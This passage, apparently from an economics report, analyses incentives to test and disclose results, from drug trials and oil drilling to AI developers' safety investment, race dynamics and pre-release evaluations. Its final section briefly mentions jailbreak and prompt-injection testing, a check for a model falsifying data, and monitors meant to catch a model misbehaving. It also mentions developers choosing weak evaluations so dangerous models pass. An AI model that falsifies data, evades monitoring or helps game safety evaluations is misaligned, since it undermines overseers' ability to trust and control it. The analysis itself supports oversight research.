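When testing effort is certified, a seller who hides a result can't claim that he never tested. If an auditor automatically announces that the toymaker has tested, the shop will expect to see the result and will pay nothing if he doesn't show it, so no law requiring him to disclose results is necessary.

The certificate therefore has much the same effect as compulsory disclosure, and the same drawback: the toymaker no longer gains from testing. In Leister's model, partners and competitors test a little more when others can see their effort, but the toymaker tests less because he can't hide a bad result by pretending he has none.

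A certificate of testing changes nothing if a firm can request it after the test. The toymaker would request one only when he had a good result to show with it. Somebody has to record the test before the result is known, so that he can't hide a bad result by claiming he never tested.

The record also has to cover the quality of the test. If the toymaker can choose a weak test that catches an unsafe toy only half the time, a pass raises the chance that the toy is safe to only two thirds. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, model sellers who choose both the test and what to disclose. In equilibrium, these choices make an asset with no disclosed result worth as little as possible. The authors expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate such a market.

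A simple pass-fail test is enough for a seller who can get 40 by staying silent. He wants to show any result better than 40 and hide the rest, so the test only has to sort assets into those two groups. Finer grades would earn a bit more for some of the assets that pass and less for others, with no change on average.

DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a social planner could improve the allocation of assets and cut wasteful testing costs by raising the standard for a pass. According to a later version, *Test Design*, a monopoly certifier would also set a higher standard, but would reduce the amount of testing to maximise its revenue. *Test Design* compares the seller with a doctoral student who sends a paper to a journal before looking for a job. She will mention an invitation to revise the paper in her applications, but if she mentions no journal, employers can't tell whether one has rejected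 it.

The deterrent disappears if the firm has no choice about testing. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms find out, it should also make them disclose everything. They think regulators know too little to do this. A firm can meet existing testing requirements and still avoid the tests whose results it fears. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

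### Trials in the drawer

A drug company can run several trials and publish only those with favorable results. Its customers then have to guess how many trials it ran and what the unpublished ones found.

Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or not, and a trial gives the right answer 80% of the time. The company earns 100 times the probability doctors assign to the drug working. If doctors believe the company ran exactly one trial, it earns 80 if it reports a good result and 20 if it reports a bad one or says nothing.

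A company with a bad result has a 32% chance of a good one if it runs a second trial. It could then publish only the good result and earn 80 instead of 20, so the second trial is worth about 19. If the trial costs less than that, doctors should expect companies to run two. They will then presume that a company showing a single good result has hidden a bad one, and put the drug's chances back at 50%. A company that ran only one trial therefore has to run another to be believed.

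Emeric Henry (2009) calls this *The Cost of Proving Your Honesty* in the subtitle of an article on the disclosure of research results. In his model, a decision-maker who can't see how much research an interested party has done treats missing results as bad ones. The party ends up disclosing everything but, like the toymaker, does more research than it would if others could see the amount.

Matthias Dahm, Paula González and Nicolás Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, compare two remedies for hidden trial results. A compulsory registry lists every trial before it starts, and a voluntary database lets companies post their results. Together they can produce full transparency, since a registered trial without posted results looks bad. But transparency deters companies from running trials. In principle, the authors prefer the voluntary database alone. They support the registry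 only with qualifications, for cases where doctors can't correctly anticipate whether a company has run a trial.

Doctors' ability to anticipate hidden trials therefore matters. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the medical literature with the files of the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies had to register trials with the FDA to use them in support of an application, so its files included trials that doctors had never heard of.

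The sample contained 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, journals published only 3 in a way that agreed with the FDA's judgment. Another 11 were published in a way that suggested a positive outcome, and 22 were never published. A doctor who read only the journals would have seen positive results in 94% of the trials, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. The FDA already had a list of all the trials, but this didn't help readers who couldn't see it.

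ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, opened in 2000. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit in the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers who register a trial name its main outcome in advance, so they can't pick a more flattering one afterwards.

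The comparison is striking, but it can't separate the effect of registration from that of everything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, for example, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit. The trials also had public funding, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether registration discourages companies.

Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that its results will be disclosed. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on the registry, generally within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% in total, including late reports. If doctors treated a registered trial without results as a failed one, companies with good results would hurry to post them. The number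 of late and missing reports suggests that sponsors don't expect doctors to react this way, though some sponsors may be slow or may have published in a journal instead.

These three studies show that people hide results and that registration probably makes reporting more honest. They do not show how much research registration deters, because none of them counts the trials that companies decided not to start.

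### When others can use the results

Polinsky and Shavell assume that each firm sells a different product, so that one firm's disclosure doesn't affect the others. In practice, it often does. If a toymaker proves that a new plastic is safe, everyone who uses that plastic can stop testing it. A duty to publish results can therefore give firms a second reason not to test, because each would rather wait for another to pay for the tests.

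*Public Goods in Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) analyses people who can use whatever their direct neighbours find out. Suppose three bakeries stand in a row and all want to know how a new flour behaves. A test costs 1, and a bakery that can use the results of n tests gains 12 times the natural logarithm of n. On its own, each bakery would run 12 tests, because a 13th would add less than it costs.

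Although the three bakeries are identical, only two combinations are stable. In one, the bakery in the middle runs 12 tests, and the other two use its results and run none. In the other, the two at the ends run 12 tests each, and the one in the middle uses their results and runs none.

Bramoullé and Kranton show that every network has an equilibrium of this kind and that many networks have no other kind. Such an equilibrium can benefit the group when the few who test have many neighbours. In the example, it is much better for the middle bakery to do the testing, since that takes 12 tests instead of 24. But the middle bakery stops at 12 because it considers only its own benefit. A single owner of all three bakeries would run 36 tests there, because each test would help all three.

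More sharing can make things worse. Suppose two bakeries in different towns each run 12 tests and share the results with three smaller neighbours. If the two bakeries then start sharing with each other, one of them can stop testing, but its three neighbours can't see the other town's results and have to run 12 tests each. The total rises from 24 to 48. Access to all the results around it is worth about 17 more to the bakery that stopped, which is less than the cost of the 24 extra tests.

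Risco (2024), in *Network effects on information acquisition by DeGroot updaters*, drops the assumption that everyone's findings are equally useful to everyone. In his model, each person starts with a rough signal, can pay to rely partly on a better one, and then averages their opinion with their neighbours' using fixed weights (the DeGroot rule). The better signals resemble each other, so a neighbour's research partly replaces a person's own.

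In one example, a respected miller listens only to himself, while each of his ten customers gives his opinion a weight of 60% and their own 40%. The rough signal has an error variance of 1 and the better one 0.5, and switching entirely to the better one costs 1. Under Risco's equations, the miller puts a weight of one third on the better signal and his customers buy none of it. At the joint optimum, he would put a weight of about 0.59 on it. This would leave him about 0.10 worse off, after allowing for his more accurate opinion, and each customer about 0.06 better off.

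In this model, how much a person learns depends on whom they listen to, not on who listens to them. Risco finds that influential people in particular would have to learn more to reach the best outcome for the group, and that doing so may leave them worse off. The miller's customers gain enough to compensate him, but nothing in the model makes them do so.

Risco also explains when a network can settle in several different ways. If one person learns more, their neighbours learn less, so the neighbours' neighbours learn more. These reactions reinforce each other when the network has two sides, with many links between them and few within each. Either side may then do most of the research, as with the middle bakery and the two at the ends.

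### Waiting for the neighbour's well

Offshore oil is a good place to look for this behaviour because nearby tracts of seabed often have similar geology. A company can watch its neighbour drill and learn something about its own tract at no cost.

Suppose two neighbouring tracts either both contain oil or both don't, and the chance of oil is 40%. A well costs 10 million dollars, the oil in each tract is worth 30 million, and each year of delay reduces the value of the profit by 10%. A company that drills now can expect to earn 2 million. If it lets its neighbour go first and drills a year later only if there is oil, it can expect 7.2 million.

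Both companies would prefer to drill second. If neither can commit itself, there is an equilibrium in which each drills with a chance of only 1 in 27 each year, until the lease is about to expire. Each company then expects to earn 2 million, for a total of 4 million, compared with a total of 9.2 million if one of them drilled immediately.

In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (1996), Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter studied leases in the Gulf of Mexico, where a company typically lost its tract if it didn't drill within five years. Companies were most likely to drill at the beginning of the lease and near its end. Hendricks and Porter found that models in which companies wait for each other fit this pattern better than models in which companies coordinate. The early wells would be expected if some tracts looked good enough to drill without further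 information.

Charles Hodgson's *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* estimates a model of how companies in British waters decide where and when to explore, given that they learn from each other's wells. In the simulations, removing the incentive to free-ride by waiting for others to drill brings exploration forward by about a year and increases the industry's surplus by roughly 31%. Perfect information sharing between companies increases the surplus by about 38%, because later wells are better placed.

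Companies in Britain could keep the data from a well confidential for some years. The length of that period is hard to choose because, in Hodgson's simulations, a longer one encourages companies to drill but delays data that would help others drill in the right place. His percentages depend on his model being right about what companies knew and expected, whereas Hendricks and Porter's evidence of delay comes more directly from drilling dates.

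### A hub that buys too much

Laboratory experiments can control what people know. *Connectors and Influencers* (Choi, Moisan and Goyal, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,096 people in Spain played a game in groups of 4, 8, 50 or 100. Players could buy information or form links to get it from others, and they could change their choices at any time. Each paid round lasted six minutes, and the first minute was for practice.

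A unit of information cost 11 points, and a player could buy up to 20. A player with no links did best by buying 9, for 99 points. A link cost 95 points and gave full access to the other player's information and half the benefit of what that player's other neighbours had bought. This made it attractive to have a hub, a single player to whom everyone else links. In one equilibrium, the hub buys 9 units and earns 81 points, while the others buy nothing and earn 85 each.

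Groups of 50 or more have a second equilibrium, in which the hub buys nothing, 18 or 19 of the others buy one unit each, and everybody gets access to these units through the hub. With 18 buyers, the hub earns 214 points and the others earn at most 85.

Choi and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, groups of 4 to 8 players mostly failed to form the networks that the theory predicts. Players in these groups usually had to choose at the same time. When players could keep adjusting their choices, they formed hubs. The most connected player had links with 60–70% of a small group and 50–60% of a large one.

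In small groups the hub bought about 9 units, as predicted. In large groups it bought far more, over 15 units most of the time in groups of 50 and over 13 in groups of 100. The most connected players earned 27% less in large groups than in small ones, and the second most connected earned 55% less. The most connected player in a group of 50 lost points in a quarter of the observations. All the other players earned 44% more.

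Choi and colleagues think that players were competing to become the hub and misjudged what the position was worth. To check, they showed other players everyone's earnings. If people bought so much out of generosity or for status, seeing the earnings should have made no difference or led them to buy more. Instead, hubs in large groups usually bought little, and in about 40% of cases almost nothing.

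The hub bought more units than was in its own interest, but not more than was best for the group. Beyond 14 units, another unit costs the hub 11 points and is worth 1 point to each player with full access to it. In a group of 50 where everyone is linked to the hub, the best amount for the group is therefore the maximum of 20. In a group of eight it is 14, so the hubs that bought the 9 units the theory predicted bought too few for the group. Competition for the central position partly offset free-riding, at the expense of the players who competed for it.

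### Free-riding and crowding out

A baker may run fewer tastings because of the bakery across the street for two reasons. Good news may be worth less to him because the other bakery will act on it too, which is crowding out through the market. Or he may hope to use the other bakery's results, which is free-riding. If the other bakery moved to a distant town, only the second reason would remain, because it would no longer take his customers but he could still read its results. Crowding out doesn't explain why the oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico wait for each other, since one more well there makes no noticeable difference to the price of oil.

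The two effects also lead to opposite errors. In both cases in the table, two firms want to know the same fact, each test costs 1/32 and v is 4. In the first case, the firms compete, with a link of −0.1, and keep their results secret. In the second, they sell in separate markets and share all their results.

| | Tests per firm in equilibrium | Tests per firm at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 4 | 4 |
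| Competing, results secret | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Not competing, results shared | 2 | 3.7 |

The firms that share results need only four tests between them, possibly split unequally, to know as much as a firm on its own, and they stop there. A joint owner of these firms would run more than seven tests, because each result would help both firms. A joint owner of the two competitors would instead reduce their testing.

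Keeping results confidential for longer would encourage the firms that share to test more, as in Hodgson's simulations, but each would then have to repeat the other's tests. It would not encourage the competitors to test more, because their results are already secret.

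## Which AI developers have reason to under-invest, and what does a required minimum do?

Leister's examples are oil companies, recruiters and traders. The next few paragraphs apply his theory to AI developers, which means guessing how developers affect each other, so the conclusions are not findings about the industry.

### How AI firms affect each other

Two developers that sell similar language models probably have a negative link. If both are studying whether customers will trust an AI agent with their bank accounts, good news for one is likely good news for the other, and both will expand. In the theory, such rivals test more than is best for their joint profit. With a link of −0.1, they still tested too little for society once outsiders had more than about 4% as much at stake as the firm. That threshold seems low for a product that can help criminals or give dangerous advice.

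A developer that sells access to its model (a provider) has positive links with the firms that build products on it. But the provider has little reason to learn more for their sake if no single customer affects it much, as with the large mill that supplied a hundred small bakers.

Many developers are both rivals and providers. Suppose a developer has three rivals, with links of −0.1 in each direction, and a hundred customers. It raises each customer's gain from acting by 0.005, while no customer noticeably affects it. Its effects on others add up to +0.2, so the group would benefit if it tested more. But the links that influence its own decision add up to −0.3. Under the rule for weak links, with the cost function e⁴/2, it chooses a signal quality of about 0.6, while an isolated firm would choose 0.707.

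It is harder to tell whether developers under-invest when an accident at one damages public trust in all of them. Suppose each of two developers has a 20% chance of causing a serious accident, and can spend 8.5 on tests and repairs that reduce its chance to 10%. Each earns 100 if there is no accident. If either has one, the public turns against AI products and both earn nothing. The tests are worth 8 to a developer whose rival doesn't test and 9 to one whose rival does, so safety efforts are complements. There are two equilibria, and the developers may end up in either. Each can expect 72.5 after costs if both test, and 64 if neither does. When neither tests, neither gains by starting alone, because it would spend 8.5 on tests worth 8.

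Now suppose that customers blame the firm rather than the technology, so that a developer earns 120 after its rival's accident. Its own tests are then worth 10.4 if the rival doesn't test and 10.2 if the rival does, so the two developers' tests are substitutes, and the rival's tests lower its expected earnings. The direction of both effects depends on whether a rival's accident leaves a developer with more to lose or less. An embarrassing answer from a chatbot probably sends customers to a competitor. An accident that frightens the public or leads governments to restrict the technology would hurt every developer, and in that case each tests less than is best for the group.

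### One provider and its customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the relation between a provider and competing downstream firms. In one example, travel agencies use chatbots built on the provider's language model. A chatbot saves an agency money, but it might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then pays a fine or loses some reputation, while the provider bears neither loss directly.

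The provider and the agencies can both make accidents rarer by collecting data and training the model on it. Red-teaming is one way to collect such data, so testing is only part of what Tsoy calls safety investment.

The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model. Next, each agency decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell. The provider's training helps every agency, but each item of its data helps less than an item of an agency's own data, which fits that agency's business better.

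How much an agency invests depends on how sensitive its profit is to its own costs. If there are two agencies with a substitutability of 0.5, and safety training saves one of them one cent per booking, its profit rises by 1.07 cents for each booking it sells, because it can also expand a little. A substitutability of 0 means the products are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The table compares this profit gain with the gain to the whole industry and the gain in market welfare, which adds customers' benefit from lower prices.

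| Gain from saving one cent per booking at one firm | Two firms, substitutability 0.5 | Five firms, substitutability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| To the firm itself | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| To the industry | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| To market welfare | 1.40 | 1.19 |

The firm gains more than the industry because some of its new customers come from competitors. In the first case, the other agency loses 0.27. In the second, the four others lose about 0.26 each, which cancels most of the firm's gain. Competition therefore pushes downstream firms to invest more in safety than would be best for industry profit. Leister's theory gives the same result for competitors' research, but in that model firms crowd out each other's research, whereas in Tsoy's approximation one agency's investment doesn't affect another's.

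The two agencies invest too little by the standard of market welfare, and the five invest too much. Firms invest more than the welfare level only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, where m is the number of firms and γ is their substitutability. Two firms can never meet this condition. Three firms can meet it only if γ is above 0.78, and ten only if γ is above 0.42.

Investment differs from the welfare level by less than the gaps in the table, because each additional item of data prevents fewer accidents than the last. If the cost of accidents is inversely proportional to the amount of data, investment grows with the square root of the sensitivity. The two agencies then invest 13% less than the welfare level, and the five agencies invest 9% more.

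In a market of the same size, each of the five agencies ends up with about 20% less safety training than each of the two agencies, so these results don't mean that fiercer competition makes products safer. The table's figures are per booking, and each of the five has fewer than half as many bookings as each of the two. The five invest too much only relative to what would suit a market divided into such small shares.

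Market welfare also leaves out any harm to customers that fines don't cover, which Tsoy includes in an appendix. For the five agencies, the apparent excess disappears if the uncompensated harm that training could prevent is more than about 22% of the agencies' own preventable accident costs. But there is also an effect in the other direction, because safer chatbots are cheaper to run, so agencies sell more and any accidents that can't be prevented become more frequent.

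### Why the provider may do too little

The provider pays for its safety training before it knows the fee. Once the training is done, its cost is sunk, and the provider can bargain for only part of the benefit. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a fixed subscription, the provider receives half of what each agency gains from using the model.

Suppose there are five agencies, an item of data costs the provider a tenth of what it costs an agency, and 100 items from the provider are worth as much to an agency as 10 of its own. Under Tsoy's formulas, the industry would do best if the provider used about 625 items, which would be worth as much to each agency as 25 of its own. The provider stops at about 156, which are worth 12.5.

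The chatbots may be no less safe as a result. An agency that wants the equivalent of 40 items collects 27.5 of its own instead of 15, so it still reaches that level. But money is wasted, because five agencies separately do work that the provider could have done once for less.

The shortfall affects the public when the agencies add no training of their own. The provider then values a saving of one cent per booking at half of what the agency gains, which is 0.53 with two agencies and 0.71 with five. Both are well below the market welfare values in the table. With five agencies, however, the provider values the saving more than the industry as a whole does, because each agency will pay for an advantage over the others. A provider whose customers compete fiercely can therefore invest too much by the industry's own standard.

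When more training would raise industry profit, the agencies would gain from paying the provider to do it. They don't pay because each bargains alone and after the training is done. A subsidy to the provider could help, and Tsoy suggests a regulator could finance part of it by taxing the firms that benefit.

Making the provider liable for accidents may not increase investment. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody's investment changes. Additional liability can increase investment, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the accidents.

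Tsoy's main model has a single provider. He also sketches a market with several providers, where only the fees change. But there he assumes that firms are paired with providers before anyone invests in safety, so a provider has little chance to win customers by being safer.

### When a minimum helps and when it backfires

A law can require each downstream product to meet a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below the level the firms have already chosen changes nothing. If the minimum is higher, the firms collect more data until they meet it, and the provider does at least as much training as before. A law can also set a minimum for the provider. The firms may then invest less in safety, but total investment in safety doesn't fall.

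Strict rules reduce profits, and a firm may stop using the AI model if complying costs more than the chatbot saves. The provider may leave the market for the same reason. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, with accurate audits and fines large enough to deter any violation, so the analysis doesn't cover what happens when firms only appear to comply.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a less reassuring conclusion in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In the simplest version of their model, a provider brings a product to some level of safety, and a specialist may then raise that level. Revenue equals the final level. The provider's cost is the square of the level it reaches, and the specialist's is the square of the amount it adds.

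Suppose the provider and the specialist split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the provider brings the product's safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.50. If a law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below that level, the provider can leave all the safety work to the specialist, who will have to reach 0.49 alone.

| Required minimum | Provider's level | Final level | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
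|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the provider, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A lower minimum can do more damage. With these costs and an equal split, the provider stops investing whenever the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. The final level then falls to the minimum, which reduces safety by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that however revenue is split, as long as both sides get a share, some weak minimum reduces safety in this way.

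Without regulation, both sides invest too little in safety because each collects only half the revenue from the safety it adds. Both would earn more if each did more, but a promise to do so would not be credible, because the specialist could save money by breaking it after the provider had invested. Suitable minimums for both sides enforce the promise. In the last row of the table, they double the level of safety and raise each side's profit by a third.

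Laufer and colleagues also give an example with three specialists and two qualities to invest in, safety and performance. A required minimum for the specialists alone makes the products less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum for the provider prevents this.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simple quadratic costs in the earlier model and to its less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. Two differences seem to explain most of it. One is what the downstream firm does when the provider cuts its training. Laufer's specialist, if unregulated, adds 0.25 whatever the provider has done, so a cut lowers the final level and costs the provider revenue. The minimum removes this penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the difference. Tsoy's agencies pay a constant price per item of data, and as long as they collect any data of their own, they make up the difference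 without a requirement, so a weak minimum gives his provider no new opportunity to cut training.

The other difference is when the firms bargain. Laufer's firms divide the revenue before either invests, so a provider that does nothing keeps its full share. Tsoy's firms bargain after seeing the provider's training, so a provider that leaves them more work has to accept a lower fee.

Whether a weak minimum would backfire for a real AI product therefore depends on whether the downstream firm would make up for the provider's neglect even without the requirement. A bank that expects lawsuits over bad advice might, but a two-person company that can't retrain the model probably wouldn't. The concern is a law aimed only at companies like the second.

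A minimum can also apply to only some competitors. In the two-firm example with a link of −0.1, each firm runs 3.4 tests. If a law makes one of them run 8.7, the other cuts back to 3.1 because it now faces a better-informed competitor. Total testing still rises by almost three quarters. If the firms are partners, a minimum for one leads the other to test a little more.

Both models assume the regulator can observe how safe a product is. In practice, a regulator would have to infer this from tests, and a rule about test results is easier to satisfy with a poor test. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models evaluations of what an AI system could do if someone misused it. Developers or regulators can raise the detection rate by putting more research time into the tests. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the most dangerous ability they detect is a lower bound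 on how dangerous the system is.

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model in which an evaluation finds a certain dangerous ability. A model with that ability has a 10% chance of passing an evaluation that detects it 90% of the time, and a 50% chance of passing one that detects it half the time. A developer that cares only about releasing the model would choose the second evaluation. Such a law therefore also needs to set a minimum for testing effort or sensitivity.

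### When testing costs time

Tsoy's model covers only frequent, fairly minor errors, not catastrophic risks. Safety work also never slows firms down in the model, whereas a real developer that spends another month testing may see a competitor release first.

The isolated firm from the start of the report ran four tests when each cost 1/32 and v was 4. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar product, being first is worth 2.5, and each test lowers a firm's chance of being first by one percentage point. Each test now costs an extra 0.025, so the firm stops after two. The rival does the same, which leaves each firm with an even chance of being first. But each firm's gain from testing, after subtracting the 1/32 per test, is about 17% lower than if both had run four tests.

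A single owner of both firms wouldn't care which came first and would run four tests at each. Competition has therefore made the firms test too little even to maximize their joint profit, the opposite of its effect on the bakeries and travel agencies. An agency with a safer chatbot takes customers from its competitors, but a developer that tests for longer may lose customers to its rivals. A required minimum of four tests would make both developers better off if it applied to both.

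*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gives up some of its capability for safety, and the team with the most capability left wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, both know this, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. The weaker team gives up all its precautions for a chance of winning. The stronger team can then choose a safety level of just under 0.3 and still win, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If their capabilities were 0.45 and 0.4, the chance would be 95%. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, the danger can increase with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about each other.

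The result about information depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, let luck affect who wins. When two competitors learn how capable the other is, they may discover that they are close and cut corners, or that they are far apart and relax. The first effect is stronger when small leads are decisive, so public knowledge makes the race more dangerous. As luck becomes more important, the second effect becomes stronger and public knowledge makes the race safer. They also find that the danger grows if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, partly because each side then relies on the other's precautions.

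In a close and decisive race, publishing the results of a capability evaluation might do harm that announcing that a developer has run many tests would not, because only the results reveal how capable its model is. This matters when deciding what a certificate should disclose.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, apply similar reasoning to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. If a fixed amount of resources is spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the UChicago News article *Competition may push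 AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that dropped out would still suffer from another's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

The same thing happens in the example with shared trust, where a developer has less reason to be careful if its rival is likely to ruin the market anyway.

When there are only a few companies, taking resources away from them can make the race riskier, because they would have spent some of those resources on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of resources on risk reverses at the same critical number of companies.

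In their model, a company that can commit to moving cautiously leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them may benefit. Visible caution therefore has strategic value in a race, as visible testing had for the bakeries. But a certificate of past tests would not be enough, because rivals need to know that the company won't speed up afterwards. Somebody would have to monitor it continuously, as with the market stall that wanted to look ignorant.

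### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who were paired online to play a race for money. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which advanced one step, and unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

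With a maximum of 60% and nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each, and two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 27. But a player who always chose safe development against an opponent who always chose unsafe development would get only 5.4. One player's risk-taking can thus make it better for the other to take risks too.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the opponent's unsafe choice almost doubled the odds of choosing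 unsafe development next.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were behind made more unsafe choices, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the full analysis and not significant (p = 0.11) in another. Among players who had just taken a risk, the pattern was different and may have been reversed. The researchers found these effects after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

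Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an accident with a real AI system could hurt outsiders and competitors. Someone playing for a few minutes also has no board, regulator or reputation to think about. The finding about opponents fits the race models, in which one firm's haste gives the others more reason to hurry.

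In a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played races of this kind with two to five players. The models differed in how they responded to risk and to their opponents, and adding players did not consistently make them more or less careful. Some could repeat the rules but did not keep track of the state of the race, and rewording the same situation could change how they played. The study calls its findings exploratory until further runs confirm them.

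## How much do AI developers test before release, and can outsiders verify it?

In the theoretical models so far, testing effort is a number the theorist supplies. A regulator enforcing a minimum, or an auditor certifying effort, would need that number for a real developer. The main public source is the *system card*, a document in which a developer describes a new AI model, the tests it ran and what it found.

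### What the system cards contain

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the most capable model the company had broadly released at the time, gives the size of many individual tests. Some concern jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Others concern prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads while working.

| Test | Published scale |
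|---|---|
| Simulated coding work for OpenAI's own staff | 54,218 tasks |
| Automated search for jailbreaks, one measured part | about 200,000 chip-hours |
| Prompt injections by the security firm Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks |
| Check for falsified data by the outside tester Apollo Research | 10,000 runs, plus 20,000 control runs |
| Attacks on real software and hardware, set by the security firm Irregular | 226 challenges |
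| Finding the bugs in OpenAI's research experiments | 41 bugs |

The chip-hours equal a thousand Nvidia A100 chips running for a little over eight days. They count only Astra's own computing, not that of the programs that attacked it, so the whole search used more. OpenAI gives no total for its testing in chip-hours, staff or money.

Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The card doesn't state how many people they assigned or how long they looked, so a reader can't tell how much their failure proves. It does state that the human scores OpenAI used for comparison came from 12 scientists with doctorates on one test of laboratory troubleshooting and 19 on another.

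Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, reports five evaluations of the hacking abilities of its model Claude Opus 5, alongside tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The number of evaluations is a poor measure of testing effort because they differ so much in size. Two of the five are CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym, which have 10 and 869 challenges in the versions that OpenAI describes.

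Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research, and reported that outside testing by METR, a research organisation, was consistent with this. An outsider's agreement is stronger evidence than a developer's own claim, but how much stronger depends on how long the outsider had to test the model and what it was allowed to see.

### How long outsiders get

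*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the access times that developers and testers have published. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The table shows some of these entries, plus the figure for Astra from OpenAI's card.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
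| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
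| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, states that evaluating a substantially novel system often takes at least 20 business days, and the European Union's code of practice mentions the same period. GPT-5 comes closest to this, since METR received a first version four weeks before the release and worked on it for three weeks.

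OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023. Comparing that with the three days for Astra would exaggerate the change, because the seven months are counted from the start of recruitment and nobody has published how long each expert had the model. The list also omits every test whose length is still secret, and developers may be more willing to publish long testing periods than short ones.

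A short testing period can leave an outside tester unable to give a formal assessment. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. UK AISI reported on Astra, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitoring programs would catch the model misbehaving during tasks.

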